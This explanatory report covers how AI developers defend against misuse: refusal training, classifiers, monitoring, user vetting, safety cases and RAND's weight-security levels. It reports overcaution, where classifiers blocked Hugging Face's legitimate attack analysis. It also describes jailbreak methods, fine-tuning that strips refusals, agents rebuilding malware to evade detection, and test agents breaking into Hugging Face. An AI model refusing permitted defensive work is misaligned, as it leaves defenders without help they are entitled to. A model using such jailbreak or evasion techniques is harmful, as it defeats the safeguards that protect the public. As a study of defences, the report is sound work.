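# Model safeguards, access controls and weight security in preventing AI misuse

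## The layers of defence against misuse

A large AI model that can explain virology to students or find bugs in software may also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The companies that build these models try to prevent such misuse by training them to refuse harmful requests, screening what users send and receive, checking who the users are, and guarding the files that make up the model. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about which of these measures to rely on most, and about how much protection they still offer once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

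### Weights and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weight file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps that file and lets others use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can therefore update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* points out. Anyone can download, run, modify and share the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them.

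A model-level safeguard is part of the model's weights. The model may have learned to refuse a request for a nerve-agent recipe, or it may never have learned the chemistry. A system-level safeguard runs outside the model, on the host's computers. Examples include account bans and classifiers, which are separate programs that score requests or answers for harm and can block or reroute them. A copy of the weights includes the learned refusal, at least until someone retrains the model, but not the classifier or the list of banned accounts.

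### Google DeepMind's strategy

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to combine the two. It covers only severe harm, meaning incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity, and defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The plan aims to keep such users from accessing dangerous capabilities, and it starts well before any safeguards are built.

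The first step is threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might want to cause severe harm, how they would do it, and what a model would add to the means they already have. Analysts then set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's power to do severe harm compared with existing tools. Shah and colleagues worry more about biological weapons than about chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, because contagion spreads the damage, attack seems easier than defence, and the barrier to entry is relatively low.

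Dangerous-capability tests then measure how close a model is to a threshold. The model may answer multiple-choice questions, work through a task with software tools, write free-form answers for experts to grade, or help volunteers attempt something difficult. All of these are proxies. No laboratory can let an amateur try to build a bioweapon, but it can check whether a model helps the amateur pass an exam on synthesising a pathogen. Testers also have to push the model about as hard as a motivated attacker would, since too little effort makes a model look safer than it is. In one case cited by Shah and colleagues, researchers raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. It is still unclear how much effort is enough. Developers also cannot run these tests constantly, so they set an alert level below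 the threshold to leave time to prepare safeguards.

For a model that crosses a threshold, the first safeguard is safety post-training. After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of good refusals, or on pairs of answers with the harmless one labelled as better. They mix in ordinary helpful answers so that the model does not refuse everything. The effect may be shallow, as most of it comes from changing the first few tokens, or word fragments, of a response, according to one study in the paper's review. That leaves room for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards, for example through role play or by hiding the harmful question inside a maths problem. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that work, train the model to handle them, and search again. Shah and colleagues doubt that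 this will ever make a model completely robust. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on the equivalent weakness in image classifiers, and an attacker with full access to a classifier can still fool it easily.

Capability suppression goes further and is meant to leave the model unable to answer. The paper's gold standard is that restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, though sorting all of that data is expensive and somewhat inaccurate. They can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject. Researchers dispute whether any unlearning method removes the knowledge or only hides it. Hiding it still helps with a closed model, because an outsider who can only send prompts has few ways to recover it.

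Monitoring catches some of the misuse that gets past the model's training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), based on work on Google's own models, starts from the premise that current training is not robust enough and focuses on detecting harmful requests as they arrive. The cheapest detector to run is a probe, a very small network that analyses the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Classifiers built from language models can catch more but are slower and cost more to run. Human reviewers are the slowest, though perhaps harder to trick. Shah and colleagues recommend combining these methods because they tend to fail on different inputs. For instance, a small model can check every prompt and pass the doubtful ones to a larger model. The host can then end the conversation, insert an instruction to refuse, or switch the user to a weaker model. Stricter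 detection misses less misuse but blocks more innocent users, so whoever sets the threshold has to accept some of both errors.

Access restrictions reduce the number of people the monitors have to watch. The paper borrows the idea of "know your customer" rules, which require banks to establish who their clients are. An AI developer could likewise ask for identity documents and a statement of intended use, then check whether later requests match that statement. It could offer the public a version without the risky capability and give vetted users the full one. Or it could offer everyone the full model and require permission only for requests that touch the risky subject. Google has since applied a blunter restriction, initially withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*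 (2026).

Weight security is meant to stop anyone from stealing the model. Few employees should have access to the weights, and only for as long as they need it. Other software should connect to the model through a narrow, hardened interface, and special processors can keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs. Developers should also monitor the API, since researchers have shown that an attacker can recover approximate weights or details of a model's design by querying it over time.

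Societal readiness is the only layer outside the developer's systems. It is meant to keep severe harm difficult even for someone with AI help. For example, defenders can use AI to patch power utilities' software or to detect a new pathogen in wastewater early.

Finally, red teaming tests the safeguards by attacking them. Testers identify the assumptions behind the developer's argument that the safeguards are sufficient, then try to disprove them. They might split a harmful project into many innocent-looking questions, or use a fine-tuning service to weaken the model's refusals. Real attackers may put in far more effort than any paid team, so Shah and colleagues propose giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser detection thresholds. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the defences, who may share blind spots.

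### Two kinds of safety case

The evidence from all this testing goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The idea comes from older safety-critical fields, and the paper's definition comes from a British defence standard.

An inability case argues that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, so safeguards are unnecessary. It rests on capability tests, and is only as good as the testers' efforts to draw the capability out. In April 2025, DeepMind researchers could still cite early evidence that existing models added little to anyone's ability to cause severe harm. The argument soon became harder to make for the strongest models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) notes that Anthropic had by then activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections for a new model because it could not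 rule out that the model needed them.

In a mitigation case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that tested safeguards reduce the risk enough. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a safety case before external release once a model has reached a critical capability level, except for some low-risk releases that have a case of their own. The hard step is turning a test result, such as "our testers needed forty hours to break this", into a statement about risk. Shah and colleagues say this step needs more research, and Clymer and colleagues offer one method, for a hypothetical developer worried about novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

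Their model treats safeguards as a cost in time. Write N for the expected number of attempts a year, D for the expected damage if one succeeds, p(t) for the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) for how the time that attackers are willing to spend is distributed. The yearly risk is then

R = N · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once for a world without the AI assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. Safeguards affect the result through p(t). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 100 answers and could get ten a day from an unprotected model, which would take 10 days. If jailbreaking the safeguarded model adds 50 days in total, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people will have given up by then.

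Developers can use the same model to estimate how quickly they must react when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. In the example simulation, the risk crosses the acceptable limit three months later, so a promise to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month is good enough. That promise would not be enough for harm that takes only a few days to carry out. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its numbers come largely from expert judgement. Still, using the model requires developers to write down their assumptions, including that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

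### Why safeguards depend on the weights

That assumption fails if somebody else gets hold of the weights. Shah and colleagues explain that they need a security layer because someone who has the weights may be able to circumvent many of the other mitigations. Google warns that released or altered weights may allow "the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

A host's classifiers and account controls no longer apply once someone runs a model's weights on their own machines, whether they stole the weights or downloaded them lawfully. The model's refusals remain, but that person can remove them by fine-tuning, and can take as long as they need because nobody is monitoring them. Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, can protect the service it hosts, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* observes that those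 protections disappear once someone runs the weights elsewhere.

Screening and monitoring work as safeguards only while someone controls access to the model, so a developer who chooses them over weight security still relies on weight security. A safety case based on inability, which argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability, depends less on weight security. If the model really lacks the capability, and testers have tried to bring it out by fine-tuning, a thief gains little by stealing the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute considers some removable safeguards on open-weight models trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and as components that other developers can build into their products.

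A small calculation shows how lopsided the dependency can be. All the numbers in it are invented. Let s be the chance that an attacker steals the weights, a the chance that he passes user vetting, and j the chance that he defeats the safeguards once inside. Going in through the front door requires both a and j, so that route works with probability a·j. If the three chances are independent, he fails only when both the theft and the front door fail, and his chance of reaching the dangerous capability is

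1 − (1 − s)(1 − a·j)

| Invented case | s | a | j | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 10.9% |
| Safeguards ten times harder to defeat | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 10.1% |
| Weights ten times harder to steal | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.0% |
| No realistic chance of theft | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.0% |
| Published weights | 1 | any | any | 100% |

At the starting point, a tenfold improvement in the safeguards lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, because nearly all the risk comes from theft. But the result depends heavily on the attacker. An amateur has almost no chance of stealing the weights from a major laboratory, so the fourth row is the realistic one for him, and there the same improvement cuts the risk from 1% to 0.1%. A foreign intelligence service belongs nearer the top of the table, or above it.

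The formula's biggest omission is the availability of other models. If an equally able open-weight model is available, the attacker can download it, and changing s, a or j at a single company makes little difference to him. Google's risk assessments may take into account whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker protections.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A group that can place an employee inside a laboratory can probably also produce a respectable-looking customer, and one published jailbreak raises j for every attacker at once. The formula covers a single attempt, whereas real attackers keep trying until something works or the host bans them. "Success" here means only gaining access to the capability. To do damage, an attacker still needs the skill and materials to use what he learns, as well as hardware if he is running a stolen or downloaded model.

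People disagree about which defences against misuse to prioritise. Closed developers such as Google favour layered defence because each layer should stop some of the attempts that get through the others. Those who prioritise weight security argue that a single theft of the weights defeats most of the other layers at once. Supporters of open release want to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm that publishing it adds to what people can already do, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may even undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. Others expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever developers do and would rely on society's defences, such as vaccine stockpiles and the screening of DNA orders, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little evidence so far of how well such measures work against AI-enabled harm.

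## How well safeguards hold against jailbreaks and retraining

Since 2025, developers have made prompt attacks on the best-protected closed models much harder. They have made far less progress against attackers who hold the weights and can retrain the model.

### Refusal training and classifiers

Until recently, trained refusals gave little protection against a good jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the share of jailbreak attempts that three of the company's models refused with no classifiers running:

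| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The table probably overstates the improvement, because the prompts came from programs that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from a program that played no part in producing Astra's training data, so Astra cannot simply have learned to recognise those attacks. When SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested Astra with its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

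Classifiers add a barrier that does not depend on the model's own training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate example conversations from it, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers lowered the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and within about a week one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

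Even a 4.4% success rate is a problem if attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because they resemble one another, and the host can ban the account long before the fiftieth. But because attackers can retry, OpenAI also scores its models on whether they withstand every attack in a series.

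### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers so that it could sell the same model to everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless and allow only those that look clearly safe. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the blocking threshold, so with a wide margin the user still gets something harmless. When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and a weaker model, Claude Opus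 4.8, answers instead.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic says the classifiers should block all requests for ransomware, other malware or sabotage of power and water systems. They should also block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day, until Anthropic has a better way to tell who is asking. They block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find. They are meant to allow debugging, log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware.

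Days after Fable 5 launched, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and temporarily restricted the model. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

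Outsiders and developers do not always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 with several partners. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes an attacker further beyond existing tools, works on more kinds of task, needs less skill to turn into an attack, and is easier to find out about. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it scores zero whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. In December 2021, when nothing else could find it, that would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero. This is the marginal-risk standard that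 supporters of open release want to apply to models. Under it, a jailbreak becomes less severe as freely available models improve, even if nobody fixes it.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but its experts now need more time to find them. For certain kinds of harmful request, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in that time between two models released six months apart. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The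 institute also found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

These times apply only to the subjects that developers protect most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker from the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A model can therefore do well in its developer's biology tests and still give advice on abuse or fraud to anyone who makes a small effort to get it.

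The strength of safeguards also varies widely between developers. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything the testers tried, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000, but the testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models, which implies that the cheapest jailbreak cost around $140 or less. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for his purpose, so one company's strong safeguards do little to stop him if a rival sells a similarly capable model with weak ones.

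Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers automate the search too. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its search for weaknesses in Astra, counting only the computing done by Astra. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required unlocking forbidden behaviour without making the model much worse at the task.

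### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues gives a procedure for using such results to estimate how long an attacker would need to get harmful requests answered, which their risk formula requires. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get each one answered, and graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as an unprotected model's answer). For each tester, this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

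Bans need a separate test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second team tries to get around the identity checks to find out how much time to add.

Let r be the number of requests an attacker needs answered, Q the number he could get answered per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time he needs to evade the safeguards for all r of them. The model then assumes that

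p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker is as likely to succeed as before, but success takes longer. In the earlier invented example of a ten-day project, r was 100, Q was ten a day and E was 50 days.

With a universal jailbreak, nearly all of E is the time spent finding it, which may be long, because each further request then adds almost nothing. If a novice could find one in six hours, as the UK experts did, the ten-day project would hardly take any longer. If he needed a hundred times as long, it would take 75 more eight-hour days. If he could copy a working jailbreak from the internet, E would fall to nearly zero until the developer fixed the weakness. The number of expert hours is therefore a poor measure of risk without some idea of who the attackers are and how quickly the developer responds. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 also has to be compared with the attacker's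 budget. The novice in the safety case has less than $30,000, so a jailbreak at that price could use up about half his money but would not necessarily be out of reach.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. They assume, for example, that a novice asks the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards, and that large-scale harm takes at least two weeks of work. The method is hard to use where a few answers are enough to do serious damage, or where there are too many routes to harm for any list of requests to represent, so it suits a long biological project better than hacking.

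### What monitoring catches

Some attackers get useful help, and the developer finds out through monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude throughout its operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents modified and rebuilt it until the software no longer detected it. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI access keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

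These cases are strong evidence that people misuse hosted models for serious crime and that monitoring can find them. They also show that these people can do a lot of damage before they are found. The ShinyHunters affiliates had already taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider.

Anthropic's misuse cases are weak evidence about how often safeguards work. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. They also exclude operations that its monitors missed and attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models except one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers. That might mean that Fable's classifiers worked, but Fable had been on general sale for only about two months, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. To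 estimate how much a monitor misses, a developer has to run it on examples that experts have labelled, as OpenAI does with a mix of real and synthetic conversations.

### Defenders whom the safeguards blocked

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team, which did not yet know who was responsible, wanted to use AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

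Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and that the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

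Blocking this work was a mistake by Anthropic's own published standard, which lists log analysis and incident response among the tasks Fable's classifiers should allow. But a wide safety margin makes such mistakes more likely, and they hinder defenders when they most urgently need help.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but thinks the incident shows that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. Hugging Face, more cautiously, says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. The incident supports that advice well, but it cannot settle Ng's broader claim, because GLM-5.2 is equally available to attackers and one case does not show how often they benefit.

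Developers of closed models could instead loosen the restrictions for defenders whose identity they have checked. On OpenAI's test tasks that involved writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings for approved defenders.

### Retraining a model to remove its refusals

Stolen or downloaded weights come without the host's classifiers, which can provide much of a model's protection. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but without classifiers it refused only about 6% to 10% of the biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's test. The two tests used different attacks, but the classifiers probably provided most of the model's protection.

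An attacker with a model's weights does not need a jailbreak, because fine-tuning can remove the safety training. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on a single GPU for under $200. It then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests. The weakness also affects closed models whose developers let customers fine-tune them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

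Removing a model's refusals takes little fine-tuning because the model already has the knowledge and only has to change how it responds. Well-meaning users can even weaken safeguards by accident, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that standard tests often fail to detect this.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues trained a model by repeatedly fine-tuning it as an attacker would, then adjusting the original weights to make the same attack less effective. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack's settings could defeat the protection.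 The defence had worked mainly against attacks like those used in training, and a real attacker can use different ones.

### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning cannot bring back knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK institute and others. They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods that alter a finished model.

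That is a big improvement, but the attack still took little computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations here, which a single Nvidia H100 processor could do in around nine hours. A well-funded group could afford a far longer run than the study tried, though it might have more trouble collecting the text and judging whether the retrained model's answers were right. The models were also small by current standards, so the result may not hold for much larger ones, which could infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

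Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because the filtered models could use it. A user may therefore get around part of the protection without retraining the model, by letting it search the web or giving it the right scientific paper. Only the host of a closed model can screen those prompts and searches.

In October 2026, UK AISI reported on filtering in open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. Filtering was effective at removing dangerous abilities without affecting others, but the protection did not necessarily last under fine-tuning. The *Deep Ignorance* result may therefore not apply to every kind of model.

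Filtering training data works best for knowledge that is rare and specific. Instructions for producing a particular pathogen appear in relatively few documents, most of which use distinctive vocabulary, and most users will never need them. A model is unlikely to reconstruct laboratory details from general knowledge alone.

Hacking skill is much harder to filter out because it comes largely from ordinary programming. Anthropic points out that the ability defenders use to scan their own code for vulnerabilities can also help an attacker prepare an attack. A developer could delete every hacking tutorial from the training data and still get a model that finds security flaws, since it would have learned how software works and breaks from millions of harmless bug reports. Deleting those as well would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

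## Vetting users and protecting model weights

Developers cannot easily filter hacking skill out of a model, so some now offer their models' most advanced hacking abilities only to vetted users.

### From structured access to approved defenders

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use AI systems without handing the systems over. The developer then has to limit what people do with the system and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the system runs on the developer's servers.

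The following year, a group led by the Centre for the Governance of AI applied similar reasoning to the release of weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They accepted that open-sourcing had usually done more good than harm, but argued that the harm might outweigh the good for some highly capable future models. They recommended that developers at first share those models in other ways, such as controlled access for researchers.

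Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the general public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had anything similar.

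By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that some of the roughly 150 organisations Anthropic was adding ran power, water, healthcare or communications services. The number of flaws found shows that defenders can make good use of such a model, although the flaws still have to be fixed before anyone is protected.

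In October 2026, Anthropic opened a wider scheme with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
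| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and attest that they have certain security controls. Red teams must also provide evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic prohibits even approved users from carrying out extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. It generally keeps records of what they do to look for misuse, but exempts some organisations.

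OpenAI launched its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ, using a published flaw in the web software React. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write code to exploit the flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the code but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, did both. OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less, so it was no more skilled than GPT-5.5.

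OpenAI continued to block credential theft and malware deployment, even for verified defenders. It may also limit the most permissive models where it keeps no record of their use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI said at a press briefing in September that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities of its next model, Astra (Fortune, 2026).

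### Objections to vetting

When Glasswing began, Tech Jacks Solutions objected that Anthropic had left out thousands of corporate security teams, service providers and independent researchers without publishing its criteria. Attackers also target small organisations, which have fewer experts to make up for a missing tool.

Anthropic has since addressed much of this. It now publishes its criteria, and a small testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document its services and recent work. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. But independent researchers, however good their records, can still get only Defense access, which does not cover exploit development.

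The second complaint is about power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that did not get in. OpenAI regards sales to defenders as an important source of revenue, so it has a commercial interest in which defenders it approves. Published criteria limit favouritism, but the company still applies them and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing, which would address the complaint more directly.

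The third problem is fraud. A criminal can use someone else's identity, set up a plausible company or steal an approved customer's login. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates described earlier used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Anthropic now requires participating organisations to replace such keys at least every seven days, so a thief who could not obtain the replacement would lose access within a week. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier.

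Checking what a genuine customer is doing is harder than checking who they are. A passport cannot show that a website's owner has agreed to an attack on it. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting. Until developers can verify that users have permission to attack their targets, they depend on logs to catch vetted users who lie, possibly after the damage is done.

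### RAND's five security levels

Vetting users cannot stop someone who has stolen the model from misusing it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference on preventing such theft, draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to steal weights. Many are ordinary hacking techniques, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's equipment or breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Some require only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

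The experts estimated how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
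| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through a narrow interface, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Encryption of weights in use, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The levels are cumulative, and a company cannot make up for a gap in one area with extra effort in another. Excellent software security does not protect the weights if a forgotten copy sits on a less secure machine.

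From SL4 upwards, security starts to interfere seriously with the company's work. Developers have to build critical protections into hardware because they can no longer trust software alone, and the security team must be able to overrule other parts of the business. At SL5, even people with approved access must be unable to take large amounts of data out of the room. In 2024, RAND judged that this level was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

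Limiting output works because weight files are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and a thief can send out ten megabytes a second. Copying them would take about 28 hours. If the hardware allowed only a hundredth of that speed, it would take about 116 days, giving the company far more time to notice. But a service with many customers has to send out a lot of data anyway, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether a company could set a useful limit without harming legitimate work.

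They also disagreed about the top levels as a whole. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 therefore have much firmer support than those for SL4 and SL5.

### How far developers have got

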